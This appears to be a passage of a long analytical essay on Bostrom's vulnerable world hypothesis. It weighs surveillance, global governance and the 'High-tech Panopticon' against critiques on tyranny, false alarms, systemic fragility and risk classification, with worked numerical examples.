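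The mob is far-fetched, but Bostrom notes that many states already struggle to subdue organized crime. He imagines an invention, perhaps a clever digital payment system, that lets criminal groups grow much larger or do much more damage. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban also made staying out more costly as more countries joined, but it grew over years, and governments chose its purpose. A criminal version could spread in days, and Bostrom suggests that states might need powers of surveillance and control that none has ever had to stop it.

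## Matching responses to types, and the case for surveillance and global governance

The table compares how well seven main responses to technological vulnerabilities, including surveillance, work against each of the four types. Most of the verdicts are Bostrom's, and a dagger (†) marks those that go beyond what he says about that type.

| Response | Hidden risk (Type-0) | Small-group risk (Type-1) | Powerful-actor risk (Type-2a) | Many-actor risk (Type-2b) |
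|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting technology | Helps partly: a halt prevents the disaster, but only if somebody suspects the danger† | Helps partly: delay gives defences time to arrive | Helps partly: a state can give up a weapon, but its rival may build it† | Helps partly: a ban works if people have a good substitute† |
| Changing motives | Does nothing: nobody wants the harm† | Helps partly: one remaining attacker may be enough | Helps: only a few governments need to become friendlier | Helps partly: most people give in if the gain is large enough |
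| Risk assessment and caution | Helps partly: less careful people may follow | May backfire: a detailed study can instruct attackers† | Helps partly: rivals may carry on | Does nothing: one careful person changes very little |
| Access controls | Does nothing: authorized staff cause the disaster† | Helps partly: works only while an ingredient is scarce | Helps partly: keeps new states from getting a weapon, but does not disarm the others† | Helps partly: governments can limit a product, but not one that everybody needs† |
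| Deterrence | Does nothing: nobody expects to do harm† | Helps partly: some attackers do not fear punishment | Helps partly: works until a first strike becomes safe† | Helps: authorities can punish offenders afterwards |
| Preventive policing | Helps partly: police can enforce a ban, but cannot find the danger† | Helps: police can stop people while they prepare | May backfire: stronger states may fight bigger wars | Helps partly: needed only where later punishment comes too late |
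| Global governance | Helps partly: can bind every laboratory, but may misjudge the danger† | Helps partly: can make reluctant states police their citizens | Helps: can ban a weapon and inspect every state | Helps: can stop states from free-riding |

Bostrom says little about how to respond to hidden risks. A world authority could misjudge such a risk as easily as anyone, and its mistake would apply everywhere. He claims that extreme policing and strong global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, but hidden risks are an exception. He also admits that powerful surveillance might make leaders either more or less prone to foolish decisions that create hidden risks.

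The row on risk assessment covers both one actor's caution and published research. One actor's caution does nothing about a risk that many actors create, but research on the ozone layer helped persuade governments to act.

### The argument for two general remedies

Bostrom arrives at policing and global governance by ruling out the alternatives. He rejects a general halt to invention and thinks changing people's motives would give only partial protection unless somebody re-engineered human nature worldwide. Secrecy, access controls and deterrence fail against a weapon that is simple, uses common materials and appeals to people who do not fear death. The remaining option is to close the two gaps in the semi-anarchic default condition: weak control of individuals and weak control of states.

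He sets a demanding standard for closing them. Police would have to prevent, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, even if no threat could deter them. Global governance would have to make states cooperate even when they had strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign it.

The powers he has in mind are narrow in purpose. The police need to suppress only acts that almost everybody opposes, and the global institution needs to settle only disputes that could devastate civilization. But an institution strong enough to disarm a superpower could presumably use that strength for other purposes, whatever its founders intended.

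Some dangers require both surveillance and global governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that failed to control its citizens would endanger everybody. Bostrom compares a state that refused to control them, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. If each of about 195 states had a 99 per cent chance of preventing every release on its territory, and their failures were independent, the chance that all succeeded would be only about 14 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance each, it would be about 82 per cent.

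The elimination argument shows that each of the other measures is incomplete, but it does not address how well they might work together. If three independent controls each stopped 80 per cent of attempts, fewer than 1 per cent would get through. That would be a great improvement, but it might not be enough for a weapon that many people could make. If ten million people could make one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one successful attack would still be about 8 per cent that year and 55 per cent over ten years.

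### Why waiting may be too late

Bostrom doubts that governments would have enough time to build systems for surveillance and global governance if they waited for a black ball to appear. International agreements are slow because governments have to understand the problem, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. A few holdouts can delay the process for decades, and by the time one of them agrees, another country may have changed its mind.

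Bostrom's main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) also concludes that the liberal international order has not dealt with the nuclear threat, because it prioritized liberal internationalism and maintaining the existing nuclear order. Bostrom argues against staking civilization's survival on the hope that governments would try harder if the danger were greater, since a more dangerous technology could also give states stronger reasons to cheat.

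The time available to respond could even be negative. People may deny that a danger exists until it is too late, or officials may be unable to explain the danger without telling attackers how to cause it. A surveillance system would take many years to build and make reliable, whereas a blogger could turn a laboratory's published result into a weapon within days.

The timing argument is strongest for a simple method that anyone can use as soon as they read about it, and weaker for technologies that need years of visible work. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria expected that making them would take at least a decade, which gives governments time to agree on specific controls. But the next danger may come with less notice.

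Bostrom suggests that a state could build the surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby. Police would be able to watch everyone but would make little use of that ability until an emergency. This would solve the timing problem, but it would also create some of the dangers of mass surveillance before anyone knew whether the system was needed.

### The "High-tech Panopticon"

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the original panopticon, a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to classify what the wearer is doing.

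If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to an officer at a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest people who ignore repeated warnings. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them. Both software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

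Bostrom deliberately chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of everything such a system could do. He offers it as an illustration of intense surveillance, not a detailed plan. But he writes in his summary for policymakers that a general capacity to deal with easy weapons of mass destruction would require ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance, so he thinks such surveillance could become necessary.

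Whether the surveillance system could stop an attack would depend on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from innocent activity. A person assembling a bulky bomb would be easier to detect than a biologist misusing an ordinary laboratory. Encryption would do little to hide communications from the system, because the cameras could record what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

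Such a system might develop gradually, as people accept more monitoring because it is convenient, helps companies sell advertising or prevents crimes such as child abuse, until full surveillance is only a small further step. Governments could also build it in a crash programme after an attack. A partial version would tag only people whom the authorities considered especially dangerous.

### What it would cost

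Bostrom writes that if the annual cost fell to about $140 a person, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is true depends on how one measures GDP. One method converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Another, purchasing-power parity, adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries, which raises their measured output and therefore the world's. The shares below use output figures from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), and the output figures for 2026 are projections.

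| Year | People | Total annual cost | Share of GDP at market rates | Share at purchasing-power parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | $1.08 trillion | 1.2 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | $1.16 trillion | 0.9 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

When Bostrom published his paper, the claim was true only at purchasing-power parity. Economic growth and inflation have since made it true at market rates too, if the cost is still $140. Neither measure is ideal, because market rates suit cameras and computer chips, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing-power parity suits the wages of local staff.

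Output per person also varies widely around the world average. In a country that produces $1,000 per person, $140 per person would be 14 per cent of output. Richer countries would therefore have to pay for much of the system, and they would probably want some control over it.

The $140 price is hypothetical, and the actual cost would depend heavily on false alarms. If an officer costs $20,000 a year and works 1,800 hours, one five-minute review per person per year would require about 380,000 officers worldwide and cost less than $8 billion. One review per person per day would require about 140 million officers and cost $2.8 trillion, more than twice the whole budget.

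Bostrom thinks the surveillance system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many forms of crime, which would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That is possible, but it assumes that the system works as intended and that governments close the institutions it replaces.

### How many innocent people would it flag?

If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 plotters. A test that detected 99 per cent of them would catch 7,920, but even a low rate of false alarms would flag a huge number of innocent people.

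| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 80 million | About 10,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 8 million | About 1,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 800,000 | About 100 |

In the "easy nukes" scenario, Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every plotter. To achieve that ratio, a test for plotters could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000. He also mentions a policy of imprisoning anybody with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. If the test wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people, a flagged person would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter, well below that threshold.

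The number of false alarms also depends on the period the error rate covers. If a system checked everybody daily and the 0.01 per cent rate applied to each check, it would produce 800,000 false alarms a day.

In the "High-tech Panopticon", an officer investigates an alarm before anyone is imprisoned, which partly addresses the problem of false alarms. Most of these would presumably end with a conversation. If an independent second check caught 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of innocent people, the ratio would fall from 1,000 innocent people per plotter to about ten. Milder penalties, such as barring people from dangerous equipment instead of locking them up when the evidence against them is weak, would also reduce the harm from mistakes.

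Bostrom suggests that 100 random citizens could watch each anonymous recording, which would go to the authorities if at least ten found it suspicious. This would work well only if the viewers seldom made mistakes. If each viewer wrongly suspected 5 per cent of innocent recordings, about 3 per cent of those recordings would reach the authorities. If each viewer wrongly suspected 10 per cent, about 55 per cent would.

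A stricter second test also lets more plotters escape. The first test alone would miss 80 of the 8,000, and the two together would miss about 160. In the "easy nukes" scenario, civilization might survive 160 ruined cities, though with terrible loss of life. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, 160 undetected plotters would almost certainly be too many.

### Could anyone keep control of the system?

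Bostrom himself lists many ways such powers could go wrong. A dictatorship could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to suppress unpopular beliefs. People who thought everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. If a harmful ideology or special-interest group captured a world government, no rival country would remain to show that a better system was possible.

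A standby system would not avoid these dangers. Bostrom calls it "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on for its own purposes. He quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who warns that a network of cameras could operate lawfully for years and still become a powerful tool of control in the wrong hands.

His proposed safeguard is "structured transparency". The system could operate only with permission from several independent bodies, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose five bodies had to agree, and each had a 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control. If these chances were independent, the dictator would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of controlling the system. But if each body independently had a 95 per cent chance of answering in time in an emergency, the chance that all five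 did so would be only 77 per cent.

A rule that any three of the five bodies could authorize action would raise the chance of a timely answer to 99.9 per cent and a dictator's chance of control to about 0.9 per cent. The weak point is the assumption that the bodies are independent. A party that won power could appoint its supporters to all five, and cryptography would not help if the people who held the keys cooperated with that party. Bostrom concedes that somebody could subvert even a well-intentioned project, and that other governments might copy the surveillance without the safeguards.

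He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism if it kept a frightened government from starting a worse one in a crisis. This is reasonable, but the careful project would also leave a working system for such a government to take over.

In a note, Bostrom considers rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power. Today this would usually provoke revolts and ruin the economy, but an AI police force could suppress resistance and robots could replace workers. He expects the same technologies to weaken the motive for mass killing, because the police could keep a ruler in power without killing on that scale and a richer economy could support everybody at little cost. This is reassuring only if the ruler has no other reason to kill.

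### Who would decide for humanity?

Scholars of international relations call it "securitization" when leaders present something as a threat to survival and so justify exceptional measures. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, argues that security policy should protect humankind as a whole from threats that people have created, and that a "national security" approach could make such threats worse. The Cold War arms race fits his argument, since each side made itself feel safer by building weapons that endangered everyone.

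A security policy for all of humanity requires somebody to decide what humanity needs. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears with the same main title, warn that a global security elite could pursue the interests of dominant states and call them the interests of humanity. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and near, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain. A policy against every possible risk could therefore justify emergency powers that never end.

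Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, because the measures Bostrom suggests become more oppressive only as the danger grows. But this does not settle who would judge the size of the danger, and Bostrom's own argument partly supports Hobson and Corry's concern. Bostrom says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis goes, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to dominate and impose its will on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. That might stop a war or a pathogen, but billions of people would have had no say in it.

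*Democratising Risk* uses "response risk" for the chance that researchers recommend a remedy that does more harm than good. It recommends that researchers state their moral and empirical assumptions openly, include a wider range of approaches and make their judgements more democratic. These measures would help with dangers that people can discuss in public, but they would be much harder to apply to a simple weapon whose method officials had to keep secret.

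### Would repression create more attackers?

Ćirković fears that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death and is then sent to a labour brigade. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

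He describes a vicious circle in which gradual increases in surveillance lead to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and makes still more surveillance seem necessary. Some people would adopt the regime's contempt for human life, and others would lose hope in humanity because of what the regime did. He therefore recommends opposing totalitarian movements and helping radicalized people abandon their views. This could provide more time, even if some attackers remained.

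Even in the novel, radicalization has more than one cause, since environmental ideology radicalized Ye's main collaborator, an American billionaire. The effect would also have to be large to outweigh the benefit of a system that worked well. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of attacks, the number of attackers would have to grow more than a hundredfold for more attacks to succeed than without it. If it stopped only half, doubling the number would cancel the benefit. The danger is therefore greatest when a system is oppressive enough to make enemies but too weak to stop them, and a surveillance state might well spend years in that condition while it was being built.

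### Could a map of technology make surveillance unnecessary?

Ćirković would rather avoid dangerous technologies than watch everybody who might use them. His map of possible inventions would show which earlier inventions each technology depends on, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. He compares the map to the knowledge of a car mechanic, who doesn't know the specifications of every part but knows what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail.

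Companies already use methods that could help build such a map, including patent analysis and Delphi surveys, in which experts revise their forecasts after seeing what the others think. Ćirković points to aerospace research that ranks such methods by several criteria while allowing for vague or conflicting evidence. But a method that suits a known industry may not predict an unexpected discovery.

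A rough map could still help by showing that several lines of research depend on one tool, which governments could then monitor before anyone completed the weapon. But a detailed map of weapons that are easy to make would be extremely valuable to attackers, so it would need the same secrecy that often fails to protect dangerous research. A map also would not stop one country from pursuing research that another had forbidden, so preventing that would still require some form of global governance.

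### Is the danger actually growing?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is steadily giving individuals and small groups more power to cause harm. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 response to Bostrom's paper, he writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes.

His post also quotes two people who doubt the trend. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, found that the theoretical lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially until the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons were only about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle. He also noted that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

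This is good evidence that small-group violence is not already becoming steadily more destructive. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of a black ball, which would be dangerous because it broke the earlier pattern. A 1935 graph of explosives would not have predicted Hiroshima. Averages per dollar can also mislead, because a thief who steals a weapon does not pay its development cost.

Hanson's stronger objection is to arguing from extreme scenarios. He worries that unlikely disasters could lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme scenarios can count against stronger governance as well as for it, and the two kinds are hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom lists several dangers of stronger governance but doesn't discuss them fully, partly because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that anyone looking for new benefits of governance should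 also look for new harms. He would improve the quality of government first, so that societies could gain the benefits with less harm.

### The liberal case for freedom and faster progress

A liberal could argue that the freedom to invent also produces defences. Vaccines, better masks and stronger immune systems could all protect people from an engineered pathogen without making anyone wear a surveillance camera. If most dangerous technologies can be countered in this way, faster progress would shorten the time between the weapon and the defence.

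Suppose that a new weapon brings an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack each month, and that a defence takes two years to arrive. An attacker needs to use the weapon only once, and the chance of that happening before the defence arrives is about 86 per cent. If research and production both went twice as fast, the wait would be one year and the chance would fall to about 63 per cent. Faster research alone would help less, because a defence such as a vaccine must also be made and delivered to billions of people. If research and production each take a year, doubling the speed of research still leaves an 18-month wait and a 78 per cent chance of an attack.

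Speeding up all invention would also bring new weapons sooner, so the argument more strongly supports speeding up defences specifically. It fails if some weapon has no affordable defence.

The liberal argument against a global surveillance state is more persuasive. Governments do not always solve the problems they can solve. Many states could easily stop subsidizing wasteful farming, but they continue because a small, organized group benefits. A world government would face similar pressures, and it would have no foreign competitors to make its failures obvious. It might also suppress harmless inventions that threatened its power, including the antidotes, while developing weapons to use against rebels. Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter states from rebuilding theirs, which would leave the most destructive weapons with the institution hardest to remove.

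Bostrom's claim that "effective" global governance would make the solution trivial assumes much of what is difficult, because such governance would have to be competent and well intentioned as well as powerful. But the liberal alternative is also incomplete, since competition between free countries does not by itself remove the incentive to strike first.

### A partial reason, not a verdict

Bostrom concludes that his argument gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but that other considerations may outweigh. The likelier the vulnerable world hypothesis is, he says, the more this reason counts, in rough proportion. A simple inequality shows what else an overall judgement would need. Strengthening these powers would be worthwhile, as far as devastation and tyranny are concerned, if:

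v × s > t × h

Here v is the chance that a vulnerability would devastate civilization without the new powers, and s is the share of that risk the powers would remove. t is the increase in the chance of lasting tyranny, and h is how bad such a tyranny would be compared with devastation.

If v were 20 per cent and s were a half, the powers would remove a 10 per cent chance of devastation. If tyranny were as bad as devastation, the powers would be worthwhile as long as they raised the chance of tyranny by less than 10 percentage points. If tyranny were five times as bad, the limit would be 2 percentage points. Tyranny could plausibly be worse than devastation, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation includes disasters from which civilization might recover, while a world government with perfect surveillance might never fall.

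Nobody has reliable values for any of the four quantities, and the inequality leaves out many other benefits and drawbacks. Bostrom mentions possible benefits such as less crime, milder punishments, fewer wars and more help for the world's poor. The loss of privacy and national independence would be a drawback even if no tyrant ever took control.

In practice, he advises starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, such as closer oversight of biotechnology. These would protect against fewer dangers than global surveillance, and perhaps only for a time. But they would concentrate far less power and would be easier for governments to abandon if they turned out to be a mistake.

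## Checking for dangers that the four types leave out

David Manheim (2020) argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilization could collapse without anybody building a weapon or running a reckless experiment, in which case closer oversight of biotechnology would not help. In Bostrom's urn, only a black ball destroys the civilization that draws it. Manheim suggests that white and gray balls could also become dangerous as they accumulate, because new technologies depend on older ones and on each other. He replaces the urn with a robot that explores a landscape for rewards. The robot could fall into a trap, which corresponds to a black ball, but it could also dig so deep that the ground collapses on it.

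### How harmless inventions could add up to a collapse

Manheim starts with a system that needs all of its parts. If it has N parts, part i fails with probability Fᵢ, and the failures are independent, then:

P(the system fails) = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N)

If 50 parts each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5 per cent. With 100 such parts, it is about 63 per cent. To double the number of parts without adding to the risk, engineers would have to roughly halve each part's chance of failing.

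His example is farming. A farm once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith to make ploughs and animals to pull them. If it failed, its neighbours usually did not fail at the same time, so the family could borrow from them. A modern farm may also need satellite positioning, computer chips from a few factories and software on distant servers. If the servers went down, a corn farm might lose control of its irrigation and a dairy farm might not know how much feed it had. Neighbours who used the same servers would have the same problem.

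The formula leaves out backups. If each of the 50 parts had a backup that also failed 1 per cent of the time, and for unrelated reasons, the chance that the system failed would drop from 39.5 to about 0.5 per cent. But if half of each part's failures came from a flaw that its backup shared, the system would still fail about 22 per cent of the time. Manheim similarly notes that a second copy of a program usually contains the same bugs as the first. Ecosystems are tougher because different species can often do the same job.

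From this he hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systemic fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Systemic fragility is exposure to collapse because systems depend on each other, not because of any single technology.

### What would have to be true

Manheim lists three assumptions and accepts that his hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

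1. In at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport, new technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience. Inventions that improved both in every critical system would reverse the trend, and he concedes that some kinds of computing arguably do this already.
2. Economic growth does not make resources so abundant that everyone can easily afford spare capacity.
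3. Weak points remain hard to find, so some failures come as a surprise. If engineers could predict failures, they could add a specific backup for each one.

Manheim argues that fragile parts can cause civilization to collapse only if three other conditions hold: people cannot go back to simpler technology, failures are rare enough for systems to outgrow anyone's ability to repair or replace them, and failures either trigger each other or share a cause.

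He has some evidence for each condition. Farmers discard old equipment, and skills disappear when older workers leave. Serious software flaws can go unnoticed for years, by which time the last version without the flaw may be obsolete. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves by using several suppliers of metallic paint, but they discovered a shared cause of failure in 2011, when a tsunami in Japan closed the factory that sold pigment to all of those suppliers.

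These examples show that hidden dependence exists, but not that it grows without limit. The carmakers' shortage of some paint colours was also far less serious than the death of 15 per cent of humanity. Modern airliners are far more complex than those of the 1960s, yet they crash much less often per flight. Engineers achieved this partly by studying many separate crashes, each of which left the rest of the industry working. There is only one global economy, so it offers fewer chances to learn in this way. Manheim's examples therefore support the weaker claim that fragility could grow unnoticed in some critical system better than they support the claim that collapse is nearly certain.

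### Why firms do too little about it

Even a firm that understands the danger may have little reason to pay for protection. Suppose a company's failure would cost it $1 billion and everybody else $20 billion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth $10 million to the company and $210 million to society as a whole. If the safeguard costs $50 million, the company will not buy it.

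Manheim compares this to Bostrom's example of climate change, and the incentives are those of a many-actor risk (Type-2b). A government could respond similarly, by requiring every firm to hold spare capacity. But a firm's contribution to systemic fragility is harder to measure than its carbon dioxide emissions, because it depends on what the firm's suppliers and customers do. For example, an inspection that counted the carmakers' paint suppliers would presumably have found no problem.

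Manheim argues that partial protection can even make matters worse. If firms prevent most small failures, people get fewer warnings and build more on top of the system before it breaks. This is plausible where small failures reveal a weakness that could also cause a large one. It does not show that preventing small failures is usually a mistake, since many of them do harm without revealing anything about a larger danger.

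### Where the remedies conflict with Bostrom's

Manheim agrees with Bostrom that restricting technology and strengthening global governance could plausibly reduce the danger a great deal. Unlike Bostrom, he thinks neither changing people's motives nor preventive policing would help here, because nobody wants the collapse and no single act causes it. He would instead fund technologies that increase resilience and have researchers consider how a new technology would affect the systems that come to rely on it.

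Some measures against a small-group risk (Type-1) could also increase fragility, although Manheim does not discuss these cases. Bostrom favors limiting synthetic DNA sales to a few closely monitored companies, which makes dangerous orders easier to catch. But vaccine developers everywhere could then lose their supply if one or two of those companies failed. A government could reduce this conflict by licensing more suppliers and holding them all to the same screening standard, though this would require more inspections.

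### How a global system turns a shock into a catastrophe

Manheim explains why parts fail together but says less about what happens afterwards. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) divides the path to a catastrophe into four elements. It uses the death of about 10 per cent of humanity as a rough marker of global catastrophe, somewhat below Bostrom's 15 per cent.

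- A hazard is the event or process that could start the damage, such as a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war.
- Vulnerability is whatever makes the damage from a given hazard larger.
- Amplification is the process by which the total harm outgrows the direct impact.
- Latent risk is a danger that people create now but that becomes active only if conditions change.

In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* got stuck and blocked the Suez Canal, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The hazard was one ship, and the vulnerability was that so much trade depended on one canal. People's reactions can also amplify a shock. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually pushes prices up further.

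Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has been growing more vulnerable because it is more connected, less diverse and more reliant on advanced technology. The number of air passengers, for instance, rose from 2 to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, which helps diseases spread. Food production relies on a few staple grains, and a few companies and countries dominate it.

These trends also protect people. A country with a bad harvest can import food from one with a good harvest. The paper illustrates the trade-off with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If somebody ties them together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. The average amount of damage may therefore decrease while the worst case becomes more likely. A government that judged its food system by its performance in ordinary years would see the improvement but miss the added risk.

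Latent risk is the easiest of the four to overlook. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if the spraying suddenly stopped, the planet would warm very quickly. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" would create a similar danger. Suppose millions of people knew how to make a devastating weapon, and only constant surveillance stopped some of them from making it. A long power cut would switch off the cameras, but people would still know how to make the weapon. The system would need exceptionally reliable backups, and its designers would have to foresee what could disable them.

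Recovery after a collapse could also be harder than the original rise of industry, because people have already used most of the fossil fuels that are easy to reach. But survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities instead of mining it.

Talking about "the global system" can make it seem as though nobody is responsible. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that 78 fossil-fuel producers account for more than 70 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Bostrom's types are more useful for identifying whose behaviour has to change, and the systemic account for finding measures that work whoever is to blame, such as backups for critical infrastructure and networks whose sections can run separately.

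### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Several other classifications sort dangers by something other than the people who cause them. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Exposure is the contact between a hazard and whatever it can harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of starting in the next decade, and that it would reach half the world's population and kill 20 per cent of the people it reached. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 per cent of humanity. Halving any of the three numbers halves the expected loss.

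This matters most when a hazard is hard to reduce. In the earlier estimate for small-group risk, halving each person's chance of attacking made almost no difference once ten million people had the ability. Halving the number of people each attack reached would still have halved the expected deaths. However, multiplying the three numbers can mislead because they may affect each other. For example, an attacker who can choose a target will pick the one with the most exposed and vulnerable people.

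Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities and exposures by where they come from:

| Origin | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | It comes from human nature or from humanity's place in space and time | People need food and live on one planet |
| Passive | It exists because nobody acted | A city never builds an emergency water supply |
| Active | It exists because people did too little or did the wrong thing | A safety rule covers one kind of failure and ignores another |
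| Intentional | Somebody created it on purpose | A country leaves its cities undefended so that its rival feels able to retaliate |

The illustrations are not theirs, but the last one shows why a vulnerability's origin matters. A country that gave up missile defences to make deterrence stable would not welcome advice to remove the vulnerability this created. If a vulnerability exists because nobody acted, a government may only need to make someone responsible for fixing it.

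"Governing Boring Apocalypses" calls its subject "boring" because slow institutional failures attract less attention than asteroids and plagues. It also warns that a technical fix can give politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms. For example, a government might pay for faster vaccine production but do nothing about the public distrust that would keep people from taking the vaccine. The warning is fair, but a fix that removes one serious danger is still worth having.

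### Critical systems and layers of defence

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each scenario by the critical systems that would break down, the way the damage would spread around the world, and the failures that let it happen. An asteroid strike, for instance, would raise dust that would spread through the air worldwide and block sunlight, ruining the food supply. The failure would be the lack of any means to deflect the asteroid.

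Volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could block sunlight in the same way. Bostrom's types would separate nuclear war from the other two dangers, which are not technological, but people would starve for the same reason in all three. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest considering the three together when deciding how much to spend on food that people can produce without normal sunlight. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in a decade (again an invented figure), a study of any one of them would include only a third of the benefit. They add that a measure that helps against several dangers is not necessarily the best choice, because its cost and effectiveness also matter.

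The third part of their scheme covers individuals, institutions and relations between states. They cite the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as an example of institutional failure, because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Better reactor engineering would not have removed that conflict of interest.

Arnscheidt and colleagues also cite a 2020 scheme by Owen Cotton-Barratt and others that sorts measures by when they take effect. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. Gaps in one of these layers are tolerable if the others are sound. But the scheme concerns extinction, and Bostrom's threshold for devastation is much lower. Civilization might already be devastated in his sense by the time resilience measures took effect,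 so policymakers who want to prevent devastation have to rely mainly on prevention and response.

### Choosing a strategy by how much is known

The classifications so far suggest where to look for responses. Klinke and Renn (2002), in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, go further and assign a strategy to each class of risk. Their scheme grew out of work by an official German advisory council on global environmental change, which surveyed experts about what makes a risk serious. Probability and damage were not enough, and the full list has eight criteria:

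- the extent of the damage
- its probability
- how uncertain the estimates are
- how widely the damage would spread
- how long it would last
- whether anybody could reverse it
- how long it would take to appear
- how strongly the risk would mobilize people, for instance because those who bear it are not those who benefit

A risk with modest scores and little uncertainty falls in the "normal" area, where multiplying probability by damage is good enough. More serious risks fall in an "intermediate" or an "intolerable" area. The scheme sorts risks that are extreme in some respect into six classes with names from Greek mythology. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) describes the classes as follows, and the last column gives the strategy that the 2002 scheme assigns to each.

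| Class | What sets it apart | Examples | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Great damage, very low probability | Nuclear power, dams, large chemical plants | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Great damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes, new infectious diseases, nuclear and biological weapons | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Sudden climate shifts, some uses of genetic engineering | Precautionary |
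| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting and irreversible effects that are hard to link to specific damage | Pollutants that spread before anyone finds the harm | Precautionary |
| Cassandra | Great and probable damage that comes after a long delay | Climate change, loss of species | Discursive |
| Medusa | Little danger according to experts, but great public fear | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

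A risk-based strategy relies on scientific estimates. Officials try to measure the danger, reduce the possible damage and prepare for emergencies. A precautionary strategy suits cases where estimates are unreliable, so officials limit or contain the activity while researchers learn more. A discursive strategy relies on public discussion. For a Cassandra risk, officials have to persuade people to take a distant danger seriously, and for a Medusa risk, they have to build trust and give people a say.

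The scheme is clearly better than Bostrom's for hidden risks (Type-0). His type describes a danger that nobody has noticed, so it is hard to apply in advance. Officials can recognize a Pandora risk before it does harm, because the substance spreads everywhere, lasts for decades and cannot be recovered. CFCs had those features, which could have given regulators a reason to limit production long before scientists knew what CFCs did to ozone.

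The risk classification ignores who causes the harm. It counts both earthquakes and biological weapons as Cyclops risks, although no treaty or police force can restrain an earthquake. The discursive strategy for climate change has a similar gap, because public discussion does not stop countries from free-riding when they already understand the danger.

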